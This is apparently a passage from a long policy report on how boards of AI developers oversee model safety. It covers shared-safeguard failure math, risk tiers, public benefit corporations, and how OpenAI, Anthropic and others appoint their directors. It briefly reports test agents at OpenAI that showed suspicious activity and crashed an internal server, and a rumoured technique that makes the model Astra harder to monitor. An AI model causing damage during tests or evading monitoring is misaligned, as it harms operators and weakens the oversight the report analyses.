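Suppose each of the four lines has one main safeguard, with a 2% chance of failing in a given year. If the safeguards fail independently, the chance that all four fail in the same year is 0.02^4, or about one in six million.

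Safeguards that share components are unlikely to be independent. Reliability engineers often handle this with the beta-factor model, which the engineer Karl Fleming proposed in the 1970s for backup systems in nuclear plants. The model divides each part's failures into those that affect that part alone and those with a common cause that disables every part at once. Beta is the share with a common cause. If beta is a tenth, the chance that all four safeguards fail is:

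0.1 × 0.02 + (0.9 × 0.02)^4 ≈ 0.002, or about 0.2%.

This is one in 500, about 12,500 times the first answer, and nearly all of it comes from the common cause. Halving each safeguard's failure rate to 1% would halve the result, while reducing beta from 10% to 1% would cut it to about a tenth. A board may therefore gain more by asking what the safeguards have in common than by asking for a slightly better safeguard on each line.

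The 2% and the 10% are also assumptions. The model treats a common cause as disabling all four safeguards, although a real fault might disable only two. It may also understate the problem, because people attack AI safeguards on purpose. Someone who finds a trick that works on the flagship will probably try it on the small model.

Common causes also change the first illustration. The expected number of failures stays at 0.11 a year, but if failures tend to happen together, the chance of having any in a given year is below 10%, and a year with one failure is more likely to have several.

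### Who sees which tier

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's scaling policy, usually approve a risk report first and then promptly send it to the board and the company's trust. The board and the trust must approve the report themselves when its case for going ahead depends heavily on how little Anthropic's models add to the risks that other developers already create. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, executives decide, and the board's safety committee oversees those decisions.

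The committee can also approve or reject company actions on safety and security, but Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not publicly explained which actions this covers. Tiers can make that boundary clear. Larkfield uses these rules:

- Top-tier releases and changes to top-tier components go to the safety committee before anyone starts using them, including staff.
- Managers decide on middle-tier releases. The committee gets a short summary every quarter and can ask to review any of them.
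- Managers also decide on bottom-tier releases, which the committee sees only in the inventory.
- The full board approves the tier rules and reviews the inventory once a year. It also considers any model that would be the company's first at a new level of danger, and any release that managers justify by pointing to what competitors have already done.

The main weakness of this arrangement is that a release placed in the wrong tier may never reach a director. The committee can reduce this risk by closely reviewing a few randomly chosen lower-tier releases each year.

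### When to rank again

A tier can become wrong even if nobody made a mistake when assigning it. Larkfield's staff review a tier whenever one of these things happens:

- Tests suggest that the model has reached a higher level of danger.
- The model gets new users or new tools, or permission to work longer without supervision.
- A shared component changes or fails, in which case staff review every line that uses it.
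- A serious incident occurs at Larkfield or at another developer.
- The company changes its safety framework.

Anthropic found its own incidents through its response to one at OpenAI. It also issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and the May version changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. After a change like that, an unchanged model can belong in a different tier.

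Larkfield also reviews every tier once a quarter. OpenAI treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding ways to make it do more.

A model's ranking can change quickly. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on August 7, 2026, reported that tests of the unreleased Astra over the previous few days had shown significant advances. On the night of August 6, the company had concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. A committee that reviewed tiers only at quarterly meetings might not have discussed that conclusion for weeks.

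OpenAI had also planned to update its *Preparedness Framework* before any model reached the Critical level, because the 2025 version did not specify the safeguards such a model would need. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI placed Astra at that level without making the update. Larkfield's board would avoid this by approving the requirements for each tier before any model enters it.

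## Choosing the legal form and where each model line sits in it

A developer can oversee safety well without reincorporating. The directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation can vote to keep an inventory of its models, rank them by risk and require board approval for the riskiest ones. A new legal form helps mainly when directors want to put the public ahead of shareholders, or want someone outside the company who can hold them to that. A company can also move a model line into a subsidiary with its own board. The line then gets more attention, but the new board may control little of what makes it safe.

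### What an ordinary corporation can already do

Suppose Larkfield, the invented company with four model lines, is an ordinary Delaware corporation. At their next meeting, its directors could set up a safety committee, give it the power to block any top-tier release, and set aside money for outside testers, all without a shareholder vote.

Directors of an ordinary corporation must run it for the benefit of its shareholders. This duty rarely prevents caution, because judges let directors decide what will benefit shareholders in the long run. A dangerous release can bring lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation, so a board that holds back a model can nearly always give a business reason.

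Directors run a legal risk when they openly reject a business reason for their decisions. In 2010 a Delaware judge ruled against Craigslist's controlling shareholders, who were also directors. They had adopted a takeover defense to protect the classified-ads site's community-service culture from eBay, a minority shareholder. The judge held that directors of a for-profit company could not use such a defense to protect a policy of not seeking value for shareholders.

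The hard case for an AI developer is a model that would make money for shareholders but whose possible harm would fall mostly on other people. Directors who held it back and admitted that shareholders would be worse off would be in a weak legal position. Similarly, once directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation decide to sell it for cash, they must generally seek the best price, even if the highest bidder is careless about safety.

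Board resolutions are also easy to reverse, since the same directors can undo them at the next meeting. A company that wants a more permanent rule can put it in its charter. Changing the charter normally takes a board proposal and a majority of all the voting shares, although this offers little protection if the founders hold most of the votes.

### What public benefit status adds

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose. Delaware created the form in August 2013 (Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo, *Public Benefit Corporations (DE)*, 2020). An existing Delaware company becomes a PBC by amending its charter and remains the same company, with the same contracts and shareholders. Since 2020, the amendment has required only a simple majority of the voting shares, and the same majority can reverse it.

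Section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires the board to balance shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit in the charter, but does not specify how much weight to give each. A director meets this duty if the decision is informed and free of conflicts, and isn't one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

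Suppose Larkfield became a PBC, and its research model could earn $200 million a year in public use but might also help criminals break into computers. The directors could keep the model internal and forgo that revenue, or release it if they had studied the risk and had no conflict of interest. The statute would probably protect them either way, so PBC status allows caution but does not require it.

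Few people can enforce the balancing duty. Directors owe the public no duty under it, so someone harmed by a model can't sue them for balancing badly. Shareholders can sue only if together they own at least 2% of the shares or, at a company listed on a national exchange, at least $2 million of stock if that is less.

The difference is greatest for the largest developers. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reports expectations that Anthropic's stock offering could value it at up to $2 trillion. At that value, listing would cut the minimum stake needed to sue from $40 billion (2% of the shares) to $2 million. An ordinary claim that directors ignored their duty of oversight needs no minimum stake.

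Directors of a public benefit corporation might pay nothing even if a suit against them succeeds. Under the Delaware Code, a director without a conflict of interest who fails to balance the interests the law requires has not acted in bad faith or disloyally, unless the company's charter sets a stricter rule. A charter that excuses directors from paying damages for carelessness would therefore cover this failure too.

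The reporting duty is also modest. At least every two years, a PBC must give its shareholders a statement of its public-benefit objectives, how it measures progress and how well it has done. It does not have to publish the statement or have anyone check it, but its charter or bylaws can require annual publication and outside certification. A developer could also require separate figures for each model line and shared component, so that good results for the flagship do not hide bad ones elsewhere.

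Anthropic was already a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) when it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. In the filing, it warned investors that it might not achieve its public purpose. thezvi concluded from the filing that Anthropic would not slow AI development unilaterally, and that its business plan depended on AI systems that help build their successors. Anthropic's directors may well be right that slowing down alone would achieve little, and a PBC board can lawfully act on that view or its opposite.

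### OpenAI's two entities

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. In December 2024 it proposed to turn the business into a public benefit corporation (PBC) that would control its own operations, leaving the nonprofit to do charitable work in fields such as health care and education. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, pressed it to change the plan. In a May 2025 letter, Not For Private Gain explained that directors of an ordinary PBC would have no primary duty to OpenAI's mission unless the charter gave them one.

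The final version of OpenAI's structure took effect on October 28, 2025. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes a nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, which controls a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. The Foundation appoints the Group's directors and held 26% of its stock when the restructuring closed, a stake then worth about $130 billion. Both have the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most intellectual work) benefits all of humanity.

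OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) describes an unusual clause in the PBC's charter. The board must "consider only the Mission", not shareholders' financial interests or anything else, on "safety and security issues related to the OpenAI enterprise". For those issues, the clause replaces the balancing that PBC law normally requires. A shareholder might argue that a charter cannot remove a duty the statute imposes on every PBC board, and no Delaware court appears to have decided the point. The memorandum relies on section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law, which lets a charter change how a board manages the company.

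Directors who consider only the mission may still disagree about what it requires. One might hold back a risky model for humanity's sake, while another might release it quickly because it could help cure diseases. Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission* reports that a tax filing released in November 2025 left out "safely", which had been in OpenAI's 2023 mission statement. The filing does not control the clause, because the memorandum ties the mission to the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation. Still, "safely" would have made it easier to argue that the mission favors caution.

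OpenAI also agreed to publish its older charter of principles, which covers long-term safety and includes a promise to stop competing with a careful rival that is close to building artificial general intelligence. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), that promise would legally bind the PBC only if the company wrote it into its certificate of incorporation, which it had not done.

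### Who can enforce the clause

California's attorney general can take disputes over the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of OpenAI's nonprofit, meaning all of humanity, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Either could in principle act if the nonprofit's directors decided a safety matter on commercial grounds. OpenAI is therefore subject to a kind of outside enforcement that an ordinary PBC is not. By October 2026 California was investigating the Hugging Face incident, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the company's first year under the agreement.

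The Foundation can also enforce the clause. The PBC needs the Foundation's written approval to change the article of the charter that contains the mission and the clause. The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to change the PBC's mission. The notice rule doesn't name the clause, but removing the clause would still break the memorandum, in which OpenAI promised that the charter would contain it. The two sides can end the memorandum only by written agreement.

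Ordinary shareholders could perhaps sue as well, since the clause is part of the company's charter, but they have little financial reason to enforce a rule that ignores their interests. The Foundation has more reason, but it would be suing a board that includes most of its own directors. *OpenAI Report Card* counted nine of its 11 directors on both boards in October 2026. OpenAI says it used the same people to avoid fragmented governance. The overlap saves time and keeps the parent informed, but it also means the Foundation rarely reviews a decision independently.

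The Foundation has a financial interest too. Not For Private Gain valued the Foundation's stake in OpenAI at close to $200 billion in September 2026. The Foundation also has a warrant, a right to more shares that pays off if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Critics worry that these holdings give it a reason to favor quick releases. A nonprofit parent with a fixed endowment would have less to gain from a quick release, but also much less to spend on its mission.

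### What counts as a safety matter

The memorandum does not define "safety and security issues", but the term includes everything the board's safety committee does in that role. The committee gets its authority from a September 2024 board document, which OpenAI had not published by September 2026, and from a contract between the two entities, whose terms are also secret.

Read narrowly, the clause would cover release decisions and their safeguards, but a broader reading could include how fast to train the next model, how many testers each model line gets and whether to sell models to the military. Not For Private Gain regretted in 2025 that the clause did not clearly cover lobbying, and a year later it asked whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. The campaign also cites rumors that Astra uses a technique that makes it smarter and cheaper to run but harder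 to monitor. If the rumors are true, choosing that technique was both a product decision and a safety decision.

If almost everything counts as safety, the board could seldom consider profit, and investors would struggle to know what they had bought. If only releases count, the board can weigh profit freely in the decisions that determine how dangerous the next model will be. For a company with many model lines, a sensible middle position would be to count any decision as a safety matter if it changes a shared safeguard or takes testing staff away from a top-tier model. OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing the contract.

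Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the clause in September 2026, mainly because of the Hugging Face incident. On June 27, staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them was unnecessary. After the agents crashed an internal server on July 4, the company patched it and resumed the tests three days later. The clause binds directors, who can apply it only to decisions that reach them, and it isn't publicly known whether they heard about any of this. The incident therefore shows poor judgment by staff but is weak evidence that directors put profit first.

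OpenAI's nonprofit and its public benefit corporation (PBC) may also disagree about which of them is responsible for safety. At a trial in 2026, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the PBC "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organization. He was answering a question about safety research staff, so he may not have meant oversight. Any company with a parent and a subsidiary board should still write down which board is responsible for what.

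### A division or a subsidiary

Most model lines are probably divisions. A division has a manager but no board or legal existence of its own, so the parent's directors are directly responsible for it. They have authority over both the line and everything it shares with other lines, but they may neglect the line if the flagship takes up most of their time. The easiest remedy is to assign one director to each line, or to set up a panel of managers and outside experts that reviews the line and reports to the safety committee.

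A subsidiary is a separate company that the parent owns. It can have its own directors, minutes and budget, and the parent is usually not liable for its debts. Larkfield could put its coding agent in one. Suppose the parent's safety committee has 24 meeting hours a year to cover 22 releases and four shared components, which is less than an hour for each. If the subsidiary's board met for 12 hours a year, it would have about 1.7 hours for each of the coding agent's seven releases, and Larkfield could fill the board with people who know software security.

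However, that board would control only the agent's extra training and permissions. The other things that make the coding agent safe or dangerous are shared, because it builds on Larkfield's other models and uses the same classifiers, test environment and monitoring. The subsidiary's directors could refuse to release the agent but could not order anyone to fix a weak classifier. If the parent adjusted the classifier to suit the flagship, the agent might become less safe without any decision by the subsidiary's board.

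In the earlier calculation for Larkfield, nine-tenths of the safeguard failures on each line are specific to that line, and a more attentive board might prevent some of them. But a shared cause accounts for nearly all of the chance that every safeguard fails at once. Four subsidiary boards could each do excellent work and leave that chance almost unchanged, or even increase it if each assumed that another was checking the base model.

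A wholly owned subsidiary is not independent of its parent by default. Delaware courts have held that its directors owe their duty to the parent, which can normally replace them at any time. Limited liability can also work against safety, because a parent that puts its riskiest model line in a subsidiary with little capital may lose less when that line causes harm.

British banking rules require stricter separation. Since 2019 the largest banks have had to keep their high-street banking in separate subsidiaries with independent directors and their own capital, because Parliament wanted to protect depositors from losses elsewhere in the group. Money is easier to separate than a base model that every line uses, but the rules also require banks to plan for shared services and be able to keep them running if another part of the group fails.

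Larkfield could do the same with a service agreement. The agreement would require the parent to warn the coding-agent subsidiary before changing a shared component, pass on test results and incident reports, and let the subsidiary keep the old version until it had tested the new one. The parent's safety committee would remain in charge of the shared components, and its chair could attend the subsidiary's board meetings. At OpenAI, the chair of the Foundation's safety committee can similarly attend all the PBC's board and committee meetings.

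OpenAI's safety committee also oversees model development at the company's "controlled affiliates", according to the California Attorney General's memorandum. So the committee would still oversee Codex if OpenAI moved it into a controlled subsidiary, but might not if OpenAI moved it into a joint venture it did not control.

### A unit inside a conglomerate

Google bought DeepMind, a British AI company, in 2014. In May 2021 Parmy Olson reported in The Wall Street Journal that DeepMind's leaders had spent years asking for a separate legal structure, similar to those nonprofits use. They argued that a single company should not control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks that spring. Although DeepMind was a separate legal entity throughout, Google decided the outcome as its owner.

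In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. The merged unit, Google DeepMind, builds the Gemini models that Google uses in its search engine, office software and cloud services. Separating DeepMind from Google would be harder today than in 2021, because an independent DeepMind would supply models to nearly every part of Google and depend on Google's computers. Separation would do more to protect researchers from commercial pressure than to help anyone oversee the finished products.

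Alphabet's board is ultimately responsible for these models, along with advertising, cloud computing and self-driving cars, so AI safety may get only a small share of its agenda. Alphabet could correct this without a new legal form by giving one board committee authority over all the models Google DeepMind builds, including those that Google's other divisions put into products. Google already committed itself to an independent board committee of roughly this kind by signing the White House accord.

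Elon Musk founded xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a public benefit corporation. CNBC reported in August 2025 that the company had dropped that status by May 2024. xAI merged with the social network X in 2025, and Musk's SpaceX bought the combined business in February 2026. SpaceX went public in June at a valuation of about $1.75 trillion, according to the Los Angeles Times.

SpaceX now represents xAI in the White House talks, so its board will presumably set up the committee the accord calls for. Those directors also oversee rocket launches, a satellite network and a social network. xAI's legal purpose lasted only about a year and ended well before SpaceX became involved, even though xAI's models had not become less risky. A company that wants such a purpose to last has to give someone with different interests a veto over removing it, as the Foundation has at OpenAI.

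### Choosing a state

Moving a company's incorporation to another state mainly changes how easily shareholders can sue directors. Delaware's courts have developed the duty of oversight in more detail than any others, but a 2025 amendment to Delaware law made it harder for shareholders to investigate by limiting most requests for company records to formal documents such as minutes and board papers. Shareholders in the Blue Bell case used such documents to show that the board never discussed food safety.

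Nevada generally makes directors pay damages only for intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of the law. Since 2025, Texas has let public companies set a minimum stake, as high as 3% of the stock, that shareholders must own before they can sue on the company's behalf. At SpaceX's value in June, 3% would have been worth about $52 billion. These laws probably spare directors from baseless suits, as their supporters argue, but they also remove most of the pressure on a board that ignores safety warnings.

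A developer can't avoid California's or New York's AI laws by reincorporating elsewhere, because those laws apply regardless of where a company is incorporated. It also doesn't need to leave Delaware to gain any of the safety powers described here. A company already incorporated in Texas or Nevada can set up the same committees, but its directors would face less legal risk if they neglected them.

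### Matching the change to the problem

A company should identify the specific defect and make the smallest change that fixes it. Changing the legal form takes months (nearly a year in OpenAI's case) and distracts the people who would otherwise be improving oversight.

| Defect | Least change that cures it | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| No director is responsible for some lines or shared components | Give one committee authority over everything in the inventory | Board resolution |
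| Managers can release a dangerous model without the board | Require committee approval for top-tier releases | Board resolution |
| One line gets too little attention | Assign a director or an expert panel to it | Board resolution |
| A later board could quietly drop these rules | Write the committee and its powers into the charter | Charter amendment |
| Directors fear that they can't put the public ahead of profit | Become a PBC | Charter amendment |
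| Directors still weigh profit when they decide safety matters | Add a mission-only clause that defines "safety" | Charter amendment |
| A PBC reports on its purpose rarely and only to shareholders | Require annual public reports with outside certification | Board resolution, if the board can change the bylaws; otherwise a shareholder vote |
| Shareholders could vote the purpose away | Give a nonprofit or trust a veto | Charter amendment, plus a new entity if none exists |
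| Nobody outside the company can enforce the purpose | Put a nonprofit, which an attorney general supervises, in control | New legal form |
| A line has few shared components and needs its own owners, money or specialist directors | Move it into a subsidiary with a service agreement | New legal entity for that line |

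## Deciding who appoints and removes the directors

Anyone who can replace a company's directors can usually get around the safeguards those directors set up. Suppose a founder holds 60% of the votes at Larkfield, and the safety committee blocks its new flagship model. She can vote the committee's members off the board and elect people who will approve the release. In Delaware, shareholders can normally remove directors without giving a reason, and unless the charter forbids it, a majority can do so in writing without a meeting. The committee may also give in without anyone being removed, because its members know she has this power.

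The inventory, the risk tiers and the review of shared components all depend on the board. Writing them into the charter helps, but directors still decide how the wording applies in each case. So it matters who chooses the directors, who chooses those people, and what they would lose if the company held back a model.

At OpenAI, a nonprofit chooses all the directors. Anthropic splits the choice between a trust and the company's founders. At Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX, one or two founders hold most of the votes.

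### OpenAI's nonprofit parent

The OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI Group's directors through a special class of stock, Class N. It can also remove all of them, according to Stokel-Walker (2026) in *As Anthropic Goes Public*. Investors and employees own most of the company but cannot appoint any directors.

The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit with no shareholders, and its board fills its own vacancies. A small group of people therefore chooses both its own successors and the company's board.

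Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. If all 11 attend, removing a company director takes six votes. The two who sit only on the Foundation's board would need four of the other nine to join them, and those nine would be voting on a colleague's seat or their own. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar at UCLA, told Stokel-Walker that with so much overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

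Under the terms of its 2025 restructuring, OpenAI must have at least two directors who sit only on the nonprofit board. The only two are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano. OpenAI would no longer meet the requirement if either left the nonprofit board or also joined the company's board.

Two independent directors can ask awkward questions and record their objections, but they can't win a vote. If six of the Foundation's 11 directors sat only on its board, they could replace the company's directors without the support of anyone they were replacing. They would also know less about the company. OpenAI already partly addresses this by having Christiano attend the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer, and it could give more Foundation directors the same access.

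### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes an independent body of five trustees. The trust owns a special class of stock, Class T, which elects directors but pays no dividends. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the trust could at first elect one of five directors and was later to elect three. The board now has seven seats.

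Four trustees were serving in late October 2026, and the fifth seat was empty (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in June. The newest trustee is Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Anthropic lists AI safety among the fields it wants trustees to know, but none of the four is known mainly for work on it.

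Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. Anthropic's founders helped choose the first five, of whom only Shah remains. Christiano, another of the five, later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law program at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

### Three seats, or four

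La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* reports that, under the October 2026 prospectus, the trust elects three of Anthropic's seven directors by itself, not four as most accounts say. Other shareholders elect three, and the founders have most of the votes in those elections. The trust nominates the seventh director but can appoint or remove that person only with the agreement of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control.

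The trust can therefore be sure of only three of the seven votes. If the seventh director sided with the founders on a dangerous release, the trustees could not replace that director without the committee's consent. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told La Nación that trustees who disagree with the directors "may not be able to remove a majority."

The founders' influence over the nominating committee comes partly from the trust. Nasdaq, which lists Anthropic's shares, normally expects independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts companies in which one holder controls the election of directors. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board, according to KSL's copy of a Reuters report on the filing. The company is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. She is a founder, the company's president, the chair of its board and the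 sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

A right to appoint directors also has little effect until its holder uses it. In early October, loops (2026) explained in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that one of the trust's four board seats had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders. For about five months, the trust therefore lacked the board majority it was entitled to, and the charter then in force let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break ties unless he had a conflict of interest.

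### The founders' share

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. The company has five classes of stock, and the public can buy only Class A, which carries one vote per share. Employees other than the founders get Class E shares, which carry votes on a few matters. Business partners such as Amazon and Google mainly hold Class N shares, which carry almost no votes and are unrelated to OpenAI's Class N.

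The founders control a single Class F share through a company called Founder LLC. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on nearly all shareholder decisions, including the election of the three directors the trust has no part in choosing. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) confirmed on the day of the listing that public shareholders cannot outvote the founders or the trust.

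Each of the seven founders has one vote inside Founder LLC, and a majority decides how to use the Class F share. The founders own about 10% of Anthropic in total, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), and Financial Express lists nearly equal holdings for all seven. Four founders who together own about 6% of the company can therefore outvote every other shareholder. Without a majority, the Class F share follows the split among Class A voters, so the public decides.

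This spreads power more widely than having a single controlling founder would, because four people have to agree and any of them can refuse. It is less clear how often they would refuse, since the seven left OpenAI as a group and had stayed together for more than five years when Anthropic went public.

### When a special share lapses

A founder can lose their place in Founder LLC by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed by the company for cause, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Giving shares away mostly doesn't put that place at risk. Each founder has pledged to donate 80% of their Anthropic stock, and Lichtenberg reports that a founder could give away 98% and keep a vote.

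The Class F share starts to lapse once fewer than three founders remain. Lichtenberg writes that it disappears after 90 days with fewer than three, while the Los Angeles Times puts the period at about three years. Both could be right if the 90 days start a longer transition, and The Straits Times does describe a transition period.

Once the share is gone, ordinary shareholders will elect the directors whom the founders now elect. The board will then divide into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms, so shareholders will vote on only about a third of the board each year. By default, Delaware law lets shareholders remove directors on a staggered board only for cause. These rules help a company resist hostile takeovers, but they also prevent shareholders from quickly removing directors who ignore safety.

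The trust's share has no expiry date, but Anthropic has planned for the possibility that the share disappears or passes to someone who isn't committed to the company's mission. KSL reports that directors would then still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. Those provisions leave directors wide discretion, so a new owner who could choose most of the board would gain considerable influence over how directors use it.

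### Could stockholders override the trust?

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it disclosed that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The company called this a failsafe, which makes sense for an experiment that might go wrong, but it did not publish how large the supermajority had to be. The blogger Zach Stein-Perlman argued in 2024 that the trust might be powerless, since outsiders could not tell whether a few big investors were enough to override it.

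The charter that loops examined in October 2026 contained no such override. Turning the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and a supermajority of several classes of shares. Any override would have to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published, and loops presumed that the agreement contained one. In the prospectus, Anthropic said its plans for losing the Class T share were meant to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change," which is compatible with an override but doesn't show that one exists.

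If the override survives, the listing has changed who could use it. If the agreement requires two-thirds of all shareholder votes and the Class F share counts, the founders would hold roughly 55% through that share and their ordinary shares. They would need about a quarter of everyone else's votes, and outside investors could not use the override without them. If the agreement counts stock instead of votes, Amazon and Google matter more, because each held around 9% of the shares outstanding, a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offer price.

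The earlier worry was that investors might overrule the trustees, but now the founders might do so with some investors' help. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing the agreement.

### Founder control at Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX

At Meta and Alphabet, the founders own shares with ten votes each, while most public shares have one vote or none. Mark Zuckerberg had about 61% of Meta's votes in 2025 with roughly 13% of its stock. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together had about 52% of Alphabet's votes. Elon Musk had nearly 80% of the votes at SpaceX before it bought xAI, and SpaceX's listing in June 2026 concentrated power in him, according to The Straits Times.

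Zuckerberg has 61% of the votes at Meta, so he can choose every director. Without his support, a proposal for an independent review of Meta's models would fail even if shareholders with 90% of the other votes backed it, because it would get only about 35% of the total. Page and Brin have to agree with each other to have the same control at Alphabet, since neither has a majority alone. Neither company has set a date for the founders' extra votes to expire.

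Founder control can help safety when the founder cares about it. Zuckerberg could hold back a profitable model for a year, and no investor could remove him for it. But safety then depends on one person's judgment, and he can replace any director who disagrees with him.

The table shows how much the arrangements differ once a board has dismissed the chief executive.

| Company | Who chooses the directors | Who chooses those people | Could shareholders vote out the directors who dismissed the chief executive? |
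|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Foundation chooses all of them | The Foundation's own directors | No |
| Anthropic | The trust chooses three, the founders in effect choose three, and the seventh needs the consent of both sides | Trustees choose their successors; no one chooses the founders | Not the trust's three |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | No one | Yes, Zuckerberg could do it alone |
| Alphabet | Page and Brin, if they agree | No one | Yes, if Page and Brin agreed |
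| SpaceX | Musk | No one | Yes, Musk could do it alone |

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. The board said he had not been "consistently candid" with it and gave almost no details. Four of the six directors made the decision. The other two were Altman and Greg Brockman, the board's chair, who lost that position and then quit the company.

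The four OpenAI directors who removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023 had the legal power to do so. The nonprofit's board controlled the business, had no duty to increase profits for shareholders and chose its own members. Microsoft had put about $13 billion into OpenAI but had no seat on the board and learned of the decision shortly before the public did.

The decision to dismiss Altman lasted less than a week. OpenAI's staff owned valuable stock in a company worth more than $80 billion, and many were about to sell some in a share sale that the crisis put in doubt. By Monday, Microsoft had offered to hire Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. They included Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted to dismiss him.

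Late on November 21, the two sides agreed that Altman would return. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board without a shareholder vote, and Adam D'Angelo stayed. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* describes a pressure campaign by Microsoft, venture capitalists and staff. The campaign worked because Microsoft could give OpenAI's researchers jobs and the computing power to continue their work. If enough of them had left, the directors would still have controlled OpenAI, but the company could no longer have built its models.

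The law firm WilmerHale reviewed Altman's removal for OpenAI's new board, which published a summary in March 2024. The firm found that the old board had acted within its authority, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It attributed the decision to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the directors had acted quickly, without giving important stakeholders advance notice, investigating fully or letting Altman respond.

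Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures. If she was right, the breakdown in trust was partly about safety, because directors can't oversee the models if they can't believe what the chief executive tells them. OpenAI never published WilmerHale's full review, so outsiders can't check how the firm weighed her account.

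A better-prepared board might have succeeded in removing the chief executive. The directors had no permanent successor ready and would not explain themselves to staff or investors, so the episode does not prove, as people often claim, that no board can remove a popular chief executive at an AI company. Dismissing a chief executive is also far more drastic than delaying one model line, and a delay gives few employees a reason to quit.

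### The same crisis under today's arrangements

OpenAI's directors would have the same legal power today, but they would face more pressure. The company is now worth many times what it was in 2023, so employees and the Foundation both have more to lose. When the restructuring closed in October 2025, Altman sat on the boards of both the Foundation and the company, as did most of the directors who would have to vote on his dismissal.

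During the weekend of the OpenAI crisis, investors and clients called Anthropic to ask whether the same thing could happen there. According to TIME, Brian Israel, the company's general counsel, told all of them that it couldn't. He was right that the trustees can't dismiss the chief executive, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* confirms that they still can't under the prospectus, but the directors can. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that she could see the same thing happening at Anthropic.

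Dismissing Dario Amodei would take four votes if all seven seats were filled. If he, his sister and the third shareholder-elected director all opposed it, all four other directors would have to agree, including the one who needs the nominating committee's approval. The founders could not use their 50.1% afterward to remove the three directors who answer only to the trust. This is the main legal difference from Meta, where Zuckerberg could elect a new board and return if he were dismissed.

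The board would probably face practical pressure similar to what OpenAI's board faced. Most existing shareholders can't sell all their stock for up to 180 days after the listing, and employees could sell at most 10% of theirs on the first day. If the share price collapsed, they would lose money, and most could do little except demand that the board back down. Amazon and Google both own large stakes and sell Anthropic computing power under contracts worth more than $100 billion each. Either could make the kind of offer that Microsoft made. The founders have already left one AI company together over how it was run, so the board would have to take seriously a threat to do it again.

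Alphabet's directors could dismiss Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, without much trouble if the founders, Page and Brin, supported them. If Page and Brin objected, they could replace the board.

### The case for insulating directors

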